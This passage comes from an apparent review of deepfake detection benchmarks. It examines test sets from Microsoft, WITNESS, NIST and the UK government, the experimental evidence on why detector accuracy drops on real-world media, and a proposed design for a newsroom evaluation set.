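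The separate audio files don't make up for this. Their median length is 2.6 seconds, and the words come from VCTK, a standard collection of English sentences read aloud. For the voices, the researchers used samples supplied with the speech software or recordings of people from a list of 206 who have died, because American research ethics rules don't cover the dead. Facebook had hired actors to solve the problem of consent. Using recordings of dead people is much cheaper, but the result again has little context, since the files are single sentences unconnected to any event.

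The first release also appears to contain no face swaps, although free programs such as FaceFusion make them easy to produce. On its page, Microsoft now counts face swapping as a kind of deepfake, so later releases may include some.

### No genuine clips among the generated files

The files that the researchers generated make up nearly all of the benchmark, and all of them are fake. A detector that labels every file fake would therefore score 100% on them. Calculating a false alarm rate or an AUC also requires real files.

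Biometric Update's *New Microsoft benchmark for evaluating deepfake detection prioritizes breadth* described the 50,000 files as a mixture of real, generated and manipulated content. But the only genuine recordings that Roca and colleagues describe are among the cases from WITNESS. Testers can add their own genuine clips, but the scores will then depend on which clips they choose. A careless choice could create a shortcut like the difference in frame rate in one of CivicBench's comparisons.

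The researchers claim that detectors need to learn from many generators. This is plausible, and earlier experiments support it, but neither the 2025 paper nor the abstract of the journal version, *The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS Benchmark for Deepfake Detection* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2026), reports any detector scores from the benchmark.

### A public test that buyers shouldn't rely on

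The benchmark's licence allows evaluation but not training or commercial use. Training on the test files would inflate a detector's score. Roca and colleagues admit that they can't stop companies from doing this, so they advise buyers not to judge commercial detectors on the benchmark.

Their worry is reasonable. In *Detecting Deepfakes*, a June 2026 post on the Center for Data Innovation's blog, Kertai recommended the dataset to researchers who "train detection tools", even though the licence forbids training on it. A company could also gain an advantage without training on the files, by testing many versions of its detector on them and selling the one that scores best.

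The advice leaves newsrooms and police forces without the independent comparison they need most. Researchers who know what their own detectors were trained on can still use the benchmark to find out which generators those detectors miss, but buyers rarely know what a detector was trained on. Keeping the test clips hidden would prevent this kind of cheating, but outsiders couldn't examine them, which was also true of the internet clips in the Deepfake Detection Challenge.

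### Cases from the Rapid Response Force

WITNESS launched its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023. Fact-checkers, journalists and human rights groups send it suspicious recordings and images, and forensic experts analyse them with detectors and their own judgement. The benchmark includes some of these cases, under three labels:

| Label | What the experts concluded |
|---|---|
| Likely manipulated | They found evidence that AI had generated or altered the item |
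| Likely authentic | They found no such evidence |
| Inconsistent | They could reach no conclusion, for example because of poor quality, heavy compression or an unfamiliar language |

Deepfake-Eval-2024 discarded clips that its labellers couldn't classify. Keeping them, as WITNESS does, better represents what journalists receive. But Roca and colleagues don't explain how to score a detector on the "inconsistent" cases. Since nobody knows the right answers, these cases can't count towards accuracy or AUC. Evaluators could use them to check whether a detector gives very confident scores on material that experts couldn't classify, though some of those scores might be right.

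The cases vary greatly in difficulty. One deepfake shows a former adviser to Ukraine's president speaking straight to the camera, with clear sound and no background noise. Detectors do very well in these conditions, according to anlen and Wojciak, but few fakes in circulation are like this. Loud music obscured the evidence in a recording attributed to the president of Georgia, and overlapping voices did the same in a supposed phone call between an Indian politician and a YouTube influencer. A video that purported to show the president of the Philippines taking cocaine was of such poor quality that detectors were useless.

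WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* reports that even advanced tools gave no reliable result in 36% of the Force's cases. As with Deepfake-Eval-2024, people mostly submit items they find difficult, so detectors probably fail less often on ordinary posts. The figure is still a useful warning to newsrooms, which also tend to need a detector for items they can't verify in other ways.

WITNESS told Meta's Oversight Board in May 2026 that about a third of the Force's cases were genuine recordings that somebody had dismissed as AI-generated. In one case, a Ghanaian vice-presidential candidate called a video of his speech a deepfake. The experts concluded that the video was genuine but found this hard to show, because an absence of flaws proves little. For the same reason, "likely authentic" is a weaker label than "likely manipulated".

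The experts also relied partly on detectors to label these cases, so a test on them may favour detectors that resemble the experts' own. The experts sometimes overrule their software, as they did when they recognised that their detector had raised a false alarm about a recording of Ghana's president.

The 2025 paper doesn't give the number of cases. Most of the reference numbers in its examples are below 90, so there are probably dozens of cases rather than thousands. If there are about a hundred and a third are genuine, the genuine ones would measure a false alarm rate no more precisely than the 32 genuine videos in the Purdue set. The number of cases should grow, since WITNESS's *Reality Check* reports that the organization has set up a regional version of the Force for Brazil's 2026 elections.

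### TRIED and usefulness in the field

WITNESS also publishes what it calls a benchmark, TRIED ("Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection"). It is a checklist of about 60 questions that developers answer about their own detector, and it contains no clips. In a 2026 conference version of *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak say they developed the checklist from the Force's cases up to April 2025 and from interviews with fact-checkers and forensic experts.

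TRIED first assesses whether a detector works on the files people actually have, including compressed video, noisy recordings and phone calls, and then whether the results make sense to the user. Fact-checkers often told WITNESS that they couldn't interpret a confidence score. The checklist therefore favours detectors that mark the suspicious moment or region, explain what they can't analyse and avoid giving only a "real" or "fake" label.

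Other questions concern access and fairness. Some detectors cost too much for a small newsroom, and one voice tool required users to write Python code. Dark skin and heavy compression made a video of a Ghanaian politician hard to analyse, and experts blamed training data with mostly white faces. Tools that compare a clip with verified recordings of the same person can work well for a president, but they didn't help with a local journalist in Venezuela who had too little public footage.

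Under the checklist, developers should also update their detector, tell users when they last did so, and withdraw it if they stop updating it. Finally, the checklist covers how the detector fits in with other ways of checking a clip. Developers should measure how long a person needs to get a result, and whether people do better with the detector than without it. Few of the benchmarks measure this, although Groh and colleagues found that a detector's mistakes can mislead people.

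These are sensible requirements, but the scoring is weak. A "yes" earns three points, a "to do" with a reason earns two and a "no" with a reason earns one. The maximum is 177 points, and 107 is enough for a "moderately effective" rating. A developer who had done nothing on the list but gave a reason for postponing each item would get 118 points, two-thirds of the maximum. No question requires a minimum accuracy, and nobody independent checks the answers. TRIED is therefore more useful as a list of questions for buyers to ask than as a way of ranking detectors.

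Detailed information about how a detector works can also help people evade it, so WITNESS recommends publishing only general information, such as the kinds of media the detector trained on. In May 2025, WITNESS (2025) urged NIST to include this type of evaluation in its standards for detecting AI-generated content.

### NIST's synthetic people

For Deepfakes 2026, part of its *GenAI* programme, NIST starts with realistic images of people who don't exist. It then swaps their faces or bodies, manipulates the context and makes changes intended to mislead detectors, while keeping the images convincing to human viewers. Face verification software, which tests whether two pictures show the same person, checks the results.

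NIST presents the project as a test for forensic work but doesn't specify which crimes or kinds of deception it means. It says a harder test is needed because detectors perform 45 to 50% worse outside academic evaluations, a range that matches the headline figures in Deepfake-Eval-2024.

By using synthetic people, NIST avoids needing anyone's consent or risking a real person's reputation, and it knows exactly how it altered each image. But the benchmark leaves out the public figures who appear in so many deepfakes in circulation. A detector has no genuine footage of an invented person to use for comparison, and a vision-language model has no basis for predicting what that person would plausibly say.

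The choice also makes it harder to define a genuine image. If the starting picture is AI-generated, a detector that flags it has correctly identified how it was made, but a test that counts only the later face swap as fake would mark this as an error. NIST could avoid this by adding photographs of real people or by asking detectors to find only the later alteration. As of June 2026, its page did not address the question or list any data, schedule or results.

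Another American test is aimed at fraud. Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, reported in September that the Department of Homeland Security was extending its tests of remote identity checks to cover deepfakes and AI-generated documents. Detecting fakes in an identity check is a narrower problem than detecting them in viral videos, because the company running the check has some control over how people record themselves.

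### The British framework and live challenge

The Home Office announced its "deepfake detection evaluation framework" on 5 February 2026. It plans to test detectors on deepfakes involving sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation, then use the framework to set expectations for industry, according to the UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*. To argue for action, the announcement cited a figure of eight million deepfakes, which was originally a forecast.

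Including sexual deepfakes would fill a large gap, since researchers generally can't share them. A government could test detectors on them without publishing them, and could also withhold its other test clips from companies. Biometric Update's *New UK deepfake detection testing framework, challenge aim to meet crisis head-on* compares the plan to NIST's existing tests of face-scanning products.

Microsoft hosted a four-day, government-funded live challenge in London the week before the announcement. The government said more than 350 people took part, including some from Interpol, large technology companies and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The Home Office unit that helped to organise the event said there were over 450. Sixteen teams had to identify real, fake and partly manipulated media in five scenarios, each with its own dataset. According to the government, the scenarios covered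 victim identification, election security, organised crime, impersonation and fraudulent documents.

A live event can test how well people and software work together under time pressure, which a fixed set of clips can't. However, a team's result depends on its members' skill as well as its detector, and without published scores outsiders can learn little about either.

Two weeks after the announcement, a UK government case study named more of the framework's partners, including the Alan Turing Institute and the tax authority, HMRC. It said the results would set standards for industry once the work was complete. Neither publication gives the number of test clips, a scoring rule or any detector's results.

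Campaigners and politicians have criticised the wider response more than the test. Andrea Simon, director of the End Violence Against Women Coalition, welcomed the government's efforts but said victims shouldn't have to find and report abuse, and that platforms "could and should be doing so much more". According to Biometric Update, 48 lawmakers wrote to the technology secretary about gaps in the law after the chatbot Grok reportedly produced three million sexualised images in eleven days.

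Their criticism points to a limit on what any detection benchmark can achieve. Exposing a forged speech helps because the speech does most of its damage when people believe it, but a sexual deepfake can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake. Detectors may help platforms find and remove such material, but a high benchmark score doesn't mean that a platform will do so.

In September, McConvey (2026) reported in *UK plans information defence centre as AI deepfake threat grows* that the UK was planning a National Centre for Information Defence to counter attacks by hostile states. A month later, Ball (2026) reported in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* that the Electoral Commission was building a system to warn candidates about significant deepfakes within three hours of posting.

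The commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, gave the example of a deepfake from Ireland's 2025 presidential election in which the candidate Catherine Connolly seemed to withdraw and call off the vote. To catch a fake like that in time, the system will have to distinguish it from a great deal of genuine footage of the same candidate. The fakes that Microsoft and Northwestern generated can't show how often the system would flag genuine footage as fake.

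## Which differences lower accuracy

Most detectors are less accurate on deepfakes collected from circulation than on the research clips they trained on, but the two kinds of clip differ in many ways at once. The table compares the main video test sets.

| Test set | Fakes | Genuine clips | Speakers | Scene | Faked sound | Platform processing | Share fake | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
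| FaceForensics++ | Made with 4 methods | YouTube | Mostly unfamiliar | Frontal, uncovered face | No | Before forgery; compression added later | 80% | Known from production |
| Celeb-DF | Made with 1 method | YouTube | Celebrities | Interviews | No | Before forgery | 91% | Known from production |
| Deepfake Detection Challenge, competition-made test clips | Made with 8 methods, by the organisers' count | Paid actors | Unknown | One person talking, usually | Some | Simulated on most clips | 50% | Known, but voice-only fakes count as genuine |
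| DF40 sample | Made with 10 methods | FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF | Mixed | Mostly frontal faces | No | Before forgery | 50% | Known from production |
| CharadesDF | Made with 5 models | Home recordings | Unknown | Household activities | No | None | 50% | Known from production |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Reported by users | Reported by users | Mixed | Varied, with a visible face | Yes, labelled separately | Real | 47% | Seven labellers, using sources and fact checks |
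| Purdue political videos | From news and social media | From news and social media | Mostly famous | Speeches, satire, fantasy | Sound-only fakes removed | Real | 82% | Ten annotators, then specialists |
| Microsoft, Northwestern and WITNESS, generated videos | Made with about 27 methods | None | Unclear | Clips of a few seconds | In separate files | None described | 100% | Known from production |

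Any two of these sets differ in several columns, so comparing a detector's scores on them doesn't show which difference lowered its accuracy. Moving from Celeb-DF to the user-reported clips, for example, changes the generators, the genuine footage, the scenes, the processing and the reliability of the labels. Finding the cause requires experiments that change one factor and hold the rest constant.

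### What a detector has to work with

Most detectors receive only pixels or sound, so not knowing the speaker or the claim can't explain why they do worse on political clips. The same is true of the winning detector's failure on the clips of Kim and Putin. New generators, platform processing and unfamiliar scenes can explain the lower accuracy, because they change the pixels.

*Real-Time Deepfake Detection in the Real-World* (Cavia, Horwitz and colleagues, 2024) introduces LaDeDa, a detector that scores an image in patches of 9 by 9 pixels and averages the results. Patches that small rarely show a whole face or enough of one to identify the person. After training on 2,400 images from Reddit, LaDeDa still correctly classified an average of 86% of the images from each of three social platforms.

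Adding sound to the input doesn't raise accuracy either. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* also tested two detectors that analyse sound and picture together, and they did about as poorly as the others.

The subject of a clip can still affect a detector indirectly. If all the news banners in a training set appear in genuine clips, the detector may treat a banner as a sign that a clip is genuine. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) calls such cues "content shortcuts" and notes that unfamiliar subject matter exposes them. A detector trained on many hours of one president's speeches might also learn that president's face. Both problems come from how the training clips looked, and giving the detector more information about the speaker wouldn't help.

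People and vision-language models can use what they know about a speaker to spot a deepfake. A test with unknown speakers removes this evidence, so it may understate how well they would do on equally well-made deepfakes of public figures. Using famous speakers instead should make little difference to a detector that analyzes only pixels, provided that the footage and processing are otherwise the same.

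### Unfamiliar generators

Commercial face-editing websites are a useful source of fakes unfamiliar to detectors. In *Towards Real-World Deepfake Detection*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) used nine of them to make RedFace, a dataset of over 60,000 fake images and 1,000 videos. They started from 7,411 celebrity photographs with clear, mostly frontal faces and kept the results that looked natural. They tested six detectors on RedFace, each trained on an earlier dataset.

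| Detector | Training collection | AUC on that collection | Invented faces | Face swaps | Edited features | Reenactment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet | FaceForensics++ | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| F3Net | FaceForensics++ | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| UFD | FaceForensics++ | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| CViT | Deepfake Detection Challenge | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
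| GramNet | GenImage (general AI images) | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| DIRE | DiFF (faces from diffusion models) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.93 |

The last four columns give the AUC on each kind of RedFace fake. Captions, covered faces and platform compression can't explain the drops in AUC, because the images had none of them. But the medium changed as well as the generators, from video in FaceForensics++ to mostly still photographs in RedFace. Shi and colleagues suggest that reenactment fakes were often easier to detect because they were video frames, like the detectors' training material. UFD's AUC of 0.11 on invented faces also suggests that some other difference between the fake and genuine images caused its errors.

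A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the generator. Shi and colleagues trained the detectors on one kind of RedFace fake and tested them on the others, presumably with genuine photographs from the same source throughout. XceptionNet, CViT and F3Net had AUCs of only about 0.5 on the kinds they hadn't been trained on.

Pagon and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from a general-purpose video model, using genuine videos and fakes from one generator, Open-Sora. They then tested it on 31 generators, comparing each one's fakes with the same pool of genuine clips. The AUC ranged from 0.63 for fakes from Wan to 1.00 for fakes from Open-Sora.

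To explain the range, they measured how far apart groups of clips lay in the model's features, using the Fréchet distance:

$$d = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here *μ* is a group's average feature vector and *Σ* describes how its features vary together. For each generator, Pagon and colleagues took the distance from its fakes to the genuine training clips and subtracted the distance to the nearest training fakes. A high result means that the new fakes resemble those used in training. The rank correlation between this difference and the classifier's AUC reached 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They chose the best of the model's many layers, which inflates the correlation, but they found the same tendency in images and speech. How hard a generator is to detect thus depends partly on how closely its output resembles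 the fakes used in training, so a new generator that leaves familiar traces may be easy to detect.

A new generator can make a detector miss more fakes, but it doesn't affect the scores of genuine clips. In *Attribution-Guided Multimodal Deepfake Detection via Cross-Modal Forensic Fingerprints* (2026), a detector trained on fakes from three programs still recognised genuine videos from other collections but missed many fakes from unfamiliar generators. If false alarms rise while the threshold stays the same, the cause must be a difference in the genuine footage or in what happened to it afterwards.

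### Unfamiliar genuine pictures

Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, tested six published detectors on more than 500,000 fake images. Both researchers work for Sumsub, an identity-checking company. They used two face-swapping programs, SimSwap and Inswapper, on each of three collections of real photographs, so their results show the effect of the program separately from the effect of the collection.

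The effects differed between detectors. MAT, which concentrates on small regions that may contain flaws, had an overall AUC of 0.80 for both programs. But on SimSwap's fakes it scored 0.99 with photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of everyday pictures, and 0.49 with the high-resolution portraits in CelebA-HQ. The choice of program had more effect on SBI, a detector trained on artificially blended photographs instead of existing deepfakes. It scored between 0.94 and 0.97 on SimSwap's fakes in all three collections, but its overall AUC for Inswapper was 0.76.

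Pirogov and Artemev also ran the detectors on the genuine photographs alone, and most detectors often gave them high scores for fakery. No generator had made or altered these photographs, so unfamiliar photographs must be enough to cause false alarms.

### Compression, shrinking and sharpening

Next, Pirogov and Artemev compressed the fakes as JPEG files at a quality of 75 out of 100, shrank them to at most 128 pixels, or enhanced them with GPEN, an AI program that restores blurry faces. The table shows overall AUCs for SimSwap.

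| Detector | Unprocessed | Compressed | Shrunk | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBI | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| MAT | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| CADDM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| RECCE | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| M2TR | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| XceptionNet | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.20 |

These figures are easy to misread because the researchers processed the fakes but not the genuine photographs. Some detectors improved for the wrong reason. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, MAT's AUC rose to 1.00 once the fakes were compressed, probably because it treated compression itself as a sign of forgery. XceptionNet had the opposite problem, usually rating enhanced fakes as more genuine than real photographs. The design suits identity checks, where a fraudster may process a fake before submitting it, but it doesn't show how detectors perform on a platform that compresses real and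 fake images alike.

Compression has a modest average effect in some tests and a much larger effect in others. *Celeb-DF++* reports that performance on whole videos fell by an average of 2.2% at one compression level and 7.5% at a stronger one. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) trained detectors on FaceForensics++ at several levels of compression, then tested them on DFD, a collection of similar footage. Two closely related detectors scored about 0.82 on lightly compressed clips and about 0.64 on heavily compressed ones. Compression is the likely cause, since the clips came from the same collection. The same two detectors scored about 0.70 on Celeb-DF, compared with about 0.96 on FaceForensics++, so changing the collection can lower scores as much as heavy compression does.

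*AdaptPrompt* (2025) reports that stronger JPEG compression lowered average precision on still images from 80–89% at a quality of 75 to 68–77% at 50, depending on the kind of generator. Average precision summarizes the share of flagged images that are fake across all thresholds. Mild blur lowered it less than JPEG compression did.

Face-swap websites may also sharpen their results. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Deepfake Detectors Work in Reality?*, collected 848 fakes from eight such sites. Two detectors that had AUCs above 0.92 on research material fell to about 0.53 on these. The researchers then sharpened clips from FaceForensics++ and changed nothing else, which lowered the AUC from over 0.9 to about 0.7. If sharpening did the same damage to the website fakes, its share of the loss would be roughly

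$$\frac{0.92-0.70}{0.92-0.53} \approx 56\%$$

This is a rough guide, because the effects of sharpening and an unfamiliar generator may not add up, and the experiment covered only two detectors. Ren and colleagues say that sharpening doesn't explain the whole drop. Saeed, Ul Haq and Malik (2025) also found in *Realism to Deception* that face enhancement lowers accuracy, whether the software uses AI or older techniques. People often use such software on genuine pictures, so sharpness alone is poor evidence of a fake.

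### Captions, beauty filters and lighting

*Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers more of these factors than any other study. The researchers collected over 5,000 clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms, then added common kinds of overlay to research clips to measure their effects. One was *danmu*, viewers' comments that scroll across the picture. The table shows XceptionNet's accuracy after training on three different collections.

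| Training collection | No overlay | Watermark | Subtitles | Scrolling comments | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 80.3% | 58.6% | 62.4% | 48.7% | 57.7% |
| Celeb-DF | 89.9% | 60.5% | 48.2% | 48.7% | 57.5% |
| DeeperForensics | 99.4% | 66.0% | 73.4% | 81.2% | 67.3% |

Every overlay lowered accuracy by at least 17 percentage points. Scrolling comments lowered it most for the version trained on FaceForensics++ and least for the one trained on DeeperForensics, so the effect depends on the training data as well as on how much of the face the overlay hides.

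However, overlays probably explain only a small part of the drop in accuracy on the collected clips. LAA-Net, one of eight detectors in the study, fell from 99% accuracy on its usual benchmark to 69% on those clips. When Yang and colleagues added overlays to the training data, accuracy on the collected clips rose by only about 5%. Detectors may not have learned to ignore overlays completely, so overlays could explain more of the drop than this result suggests.

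Beauty filters increased both false alarms and missed fakes. A detector called ResNet50 wrongly flagged 27% of unretouched genuine samples and 39% of those with heavy skin smoothing. It missed 22% of unretouched fakes, 33% of lightly smoothed ones and 35% of heavily brightened ones. (Yang and colleagues treat genuine samples as the positives, so the "false negatives" in their results are false alarms.) A detector could therefore raise many false alarms on a platform where many users retouch their faces, even if the fakes stayed the same.

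Lighting, pose and expression had less consistent effects. The researchers tested them with footage from DeeperForensics, whose creators filmed actors with eight expressions, nine lighting arrangements and seven cameras. Under one lighting arrangement, LAA-Net had its best accuracy (78%), while another detector, NPR, had its second-worst (61%). LAA-Net's accuracy fell from 67% on neutral faces to 60% on contemptuous ones. Studio recordings can't reproduce a handheld camera or a crowded street, so these tests don't establish how much unfamiliar scenes affect accuracy.

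### Detectors that learn the file format

A detector can also fail because its training set contained an accidental clue. Cavia and colleagues noticed that popular training sets for image detectors contained genuine pictures in JPEG format, which discards some detail, and fakes in PNG format, which keeps all of it. A detector could score well on such a set by recognising JPEG compression and labelling everything else fake.

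To test this, they took 1,500 genuine and 1,500 fake images and compressed only the fakes, at a JPEG quality of 90. This light compression made the fakes more like the genuine images in format.

| Detector | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| CNNDet | 83.3% | 50.1% |
| CLIP | 88.0% | 66.5% |
| NPR | 97.6% | 50.1% |
| LaDeDa | 100% | 52.9% |

CNNDet and NPR ended up hardly better than a detector that labels every image genuine. For CNNDet and CLIP, average precision, which doesn't depend on a classification threshold, fell much less than accuracy, so the threshold caused part of their drop in accuracy.

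The experiment doesn't rule out that compression erased the traces of forgery. But LaDeDa remained robust to compression after training on images from Reddit, even though the researchers added no compressed copies to its training set. Some traces therefore survive compression, which makes it more likely that the original detectors relied on the file format.

Cavia and colleagues also tested detectors on WildRF, their 2024 collection of images from Reddit, X and Facebook. With the usual training, six detectors averaged between 51% and 68% accuracy across the three platforms. After training on the Reddit images, they averaged between 73% and 86%. However, the researchers found genuine images through hashtags such as "#nofilter" and fakes through hashtags such as "#midjourney", so some detectors may have learned to tell ordinary photographs from AI art, which is easier than recognising a deceptive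 fake. Anyone who builds a test from different sources of genuine and fake material can still repeat the file-format mistake.

### Hard clips and wrong labels

Defenders of controlled test sets can reasonably argue that a low score on clips collected from circulation doesn't prove a detector is bad. The clips may be unusually difficult or some labels may be wrong, and both problems are hard to measure in such clips. Controlled sets allow much finer tests. The dataset in *DeeperForensics Challenge 2020 on Real-World Face Forgery Detection* (2021) includes seven kinds of distortion at five strengths each, so a researcher can find the strength at which a detector starts to fail.

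Wrong labels are unlikely to explain most of the largest drops. If a detector's true accuracy is *a* and a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random, its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

Wrong labels alone probably don't explain why GenConViT scored only 60% on the user-reported videos. For a detector that is really 95% accurate to score that low, about 39% of the labels would have to be wrong. The labellers of *Deepfake-Eval-2024* chose opposite answers for only about 2% of the rechecked videos. They may have shared some mistakes, but they are unlikely to have shared that many.

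The possibility that users reported unusually difficult clips is harder to rule out, because no one has tested the same detectors on a random sample of posts from the same platforms. Fine-tuning made GenConViT considerably more accurate even though the clips were no easier, so at least some of the original errors came from unfamiliar material, or the detector learned to exploit clues specific to the collection.

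Controlled sets can also be very hard for some detectors. *AV-Deepfake1M++* (Cai, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2025) applied 15 kinds of disturbance to the picture and 11 to the sound in a collection of two million clips. XceptionNet had an AUC of 0.55, while the best team in the accompanying competition reached 0.98, so compression and noise evidently hadn't removed every trace of forgery. But a detector that handles simulated disturbances may still fail on a clip that several people have cropped, captioned and reposted, since the combined damage may differ from the sum of the separate effects.

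### Which drops have a known cause

The experiments show that unfamiliar generators, unfamiliar genuine pictures, heavy compression, enhancement and overlays can each lower accuracy. It is usually much harder to tell which of them caused the drop on a particular set of collected clips.

The causes are clearest for fakes from face-swap websites. Sharpening could account for around half of the loss that Ren and colleagues measured on these fakes, and the generators are a likely cause of much of the rest. A lack of overlays in training accounts for a small part of the loss on the social media clips that Yang and colleagues collected. Most of LAA-Net's 30-point drop has no established cause.

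Fine-tuning on user-reported videos nearly closed the accuracy gap between those apparently made by diffusion models and the rest, which suggests that unfamiliar generators lower accuracy. But the fine-tuning data also included new genuine footage, new scenes and the platforms' own compression, so it's unclear how much each contributed to GenConViT's overall gain. New generators also can't explain GenConViT's false alarms, which are genuine videos labelled fake. Those may result from processing, unfamiliar footage or users' tendency to report odd-looking clips.

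The academic detectors' many false alarms on the Purdue videos are just as hard to attribute to specific causes. The one-frame rule probably contributed, but Lin and colleagues didn't publish results under a different rule. Their frequency analysis also doesn't show how many of the errors came from unfamiliar genuine footage.

Outside researchers can't tell why accuracy drops on the internet half of the Deepfake Detection Challenge, because they have no access to those clips.

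## What a realistic test set would contain and how to score it

Many of the unexplained drops in accuracy come from test sets whose makers couldn't tell how a clip had circulated or which software had made it. A new test set can't recover all of this information, but it can record far more of it than most existing ones do. Its contents should depend on who will rely on the results, because a newsroom, a platform, a bank and a court receive different material and are harmed by different mistakes.

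### Four users with different needs

A newsroom usually checks one clip at a time and can spend an hour on it. It can search for the original footage or call the person shown. It loses credibility if it airs a forgery or rejects real footage that a politician has dismissed as fake.

Dolhansky and colleagues noted in 2020 that log loss can suit a detector that gives experts one more piece of evidence about a clip they have already picked out. But a platform screens millions of clips, nearly all of them genuine, and needs measures that account for how rare fakes are. Its test should therefore use a random sample of uploads and count false alarms very precisely.

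A bank has to decide during a call whether to carry out the caller's request. *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) recounts how a bank manager in Hong Kong sent $400,000 to fraudsters who had cloned a company director's voice. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) argues that a test for such fraud should score whole conversations instead of clips, though Ho and colleagues have not built one. Each conversation would have a caller, a request and a moment at which the employee could carry it out. A correct warning after the money had been sent would count as a failure. The test would also need genuine calls that are just as urgent, and some fraudulent calls with no detector running, because employees stop some frauds by themselves. An attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive, for example, failed when the recipient asked a question that the caller couldn't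 answer.

A court examines one disputed file, often with plenty of time and sometimes with the device that recorded it. The court needs to know how often a method fails on that kind of recording, so an average error rate over thousands of social media clips is of little use.

### What a newsroom's test should contain

Newsrooms in several countries could build a test set together by logging every clip that anyone asks them to check between two fixed dates, before they investigate it. Collecting clips afterwards from published fact checks would favour cases with a clear answer. The log would also give them a measured share of fakes, which they need for scoring. If they dropped any clips, they would publish how many and why.

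Suppose they log 1,200 clips and eventually establish that 800 are genuine and 300 are fake, leaving 100 undetermined. These numbers are invented, but the fake share of about a quarter is close to the 24% of Full Fact's checks that involved confirmed or suspected AI.

The genuine clips come from the same log as the fakes, so they share the same platforms, topics and compression. Some will be real footage that somebody has called fake. A detector that labels these clips as fake helps people deny real events. Cakiroglu and colleagues describe a case from 2025 in which the US president called a White House video AI-generated after his staff had said it was real.

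If the newsrooms need more genuine clips of some kind, they should draw on several sources. *CivicBench* took most of its genuine clips of each kind of scene from one source, which a detector could learn to recognise. To check for this, Cakiroglu and colleagues left out one source at a time and rescored their own detector, whose AUC stayed between 0.933 and 0.949. They also shrank 924 genuine clips and compressed them once, as a generated clip would be, and no detector's AUC changed by more than 0.05. A new test should include similar checks. *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (2025) varied its genuine material well, taking 200 samples from each of a range of sources, including documentaries, phone calls and home microphones.

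Each entry should keep the file as the newsroom received it, with its original sound, caption, account name and posting date, because journalists use all of these. According to *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), newsroom verification combines a detector's score with the first known post, the accounts that spread it, the file's metadata and independent reports. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes software that supports this work, partly by comparing images with a database of debunked fakes. The newsrooms should save each post on the day they log it, because a copy saved a month later may include comments or a fact check that reveal whether the file is fake.

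The test should keep scenes without faces and clips that are only partly fake. Lin and colleagues point out that a tool limited to human faces would miss a deepfake of a stolen ballot box. Testing on partial fakes also reveals badly chosen thresholds. Miyachi and Uys tested their company's image detector on four programs used mainly to fill in part of a picture. Its AUC was at least 0.98 on each, but at the standard threshold it caught only 41% to 53% of the fakes. It caught every image from two programs that generate whole pictures. For partial fakes, the newsrooms should also record which seconds or regions changed, so they can check whether a tool flagged the right part.

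*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, calls for benchmarks that show how well detectors work around the world and in high-stakes situations. To do this, the newsrooms would need to recruit partners outside the English-speaking world and report results for each language. Three or four languages with a few hundred clips each would be more useful than 30 languages with a handful each. Mai and colleagues found that people detected fake speech about equally well in English and Mandarin, but they used a single speaker reading aloud in each language, so their result may not hold for noisy recordings.

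Labels should rest on evidence that would persuade a sceptic, such as the original footage, the camera file or an admission by the person who made the fake. Detector scores shouldn't count as evidence, because labels based on them would favour detectors that make the same mistakes. The newsrooms should publish the evidence for each label and give separate scores for the clips with the strongest evidence. The drawback is that the most convincing fakes may leave no evidence, so many of them will be labelled undetermined.

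The undetermined clips can't count towards accuracy, but they can show how uncertain a result is. Suppose a tool flags 50 of the 800 genuine clips, a false alarm rate of 6.25%. It also flags 40 of the 100 undetermined clips. If those 40 are genuine and the other 60 fake, the true rate is 90 out of 840, or 10.7%. If the 40 are fake and the other 60 genuine, the true rate is 50 out of 860, or 5.8%. The newsrooms should publish both limits, and relabel clips in later versions if new evidence appears.

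### The same clip with and without its post

The existing experiments don't show how much a caption or an account name helps. The clips of Kim and Putin differed from the clips of strangers in many ways, and the experiments with Trump and Biden varied the sound and picture, not the post around them. The newsrooms could measure the effect directly by preparing several versions of each clip:

| Version | What the person or tool receives |
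|---|---|
| Clip alone | Picture and sound |
| Clip and post | The same, with the caption, account name and date |
| Clip, post and search | The same, with access to web pages from before the newsroom logged the clip |
| Clip and wrong post | The same clip with the caption and account name of another |

Pairing a clip with the wrong post shows whether a tool's result depends on the clip or only on the caption. Captions inside the picture have to stay in every version, because removing them would change the pixels. Each person should see only one version of a clip, chosen at random, because anyone who saw two would remember the first. Software can process every version, in separate sessions.

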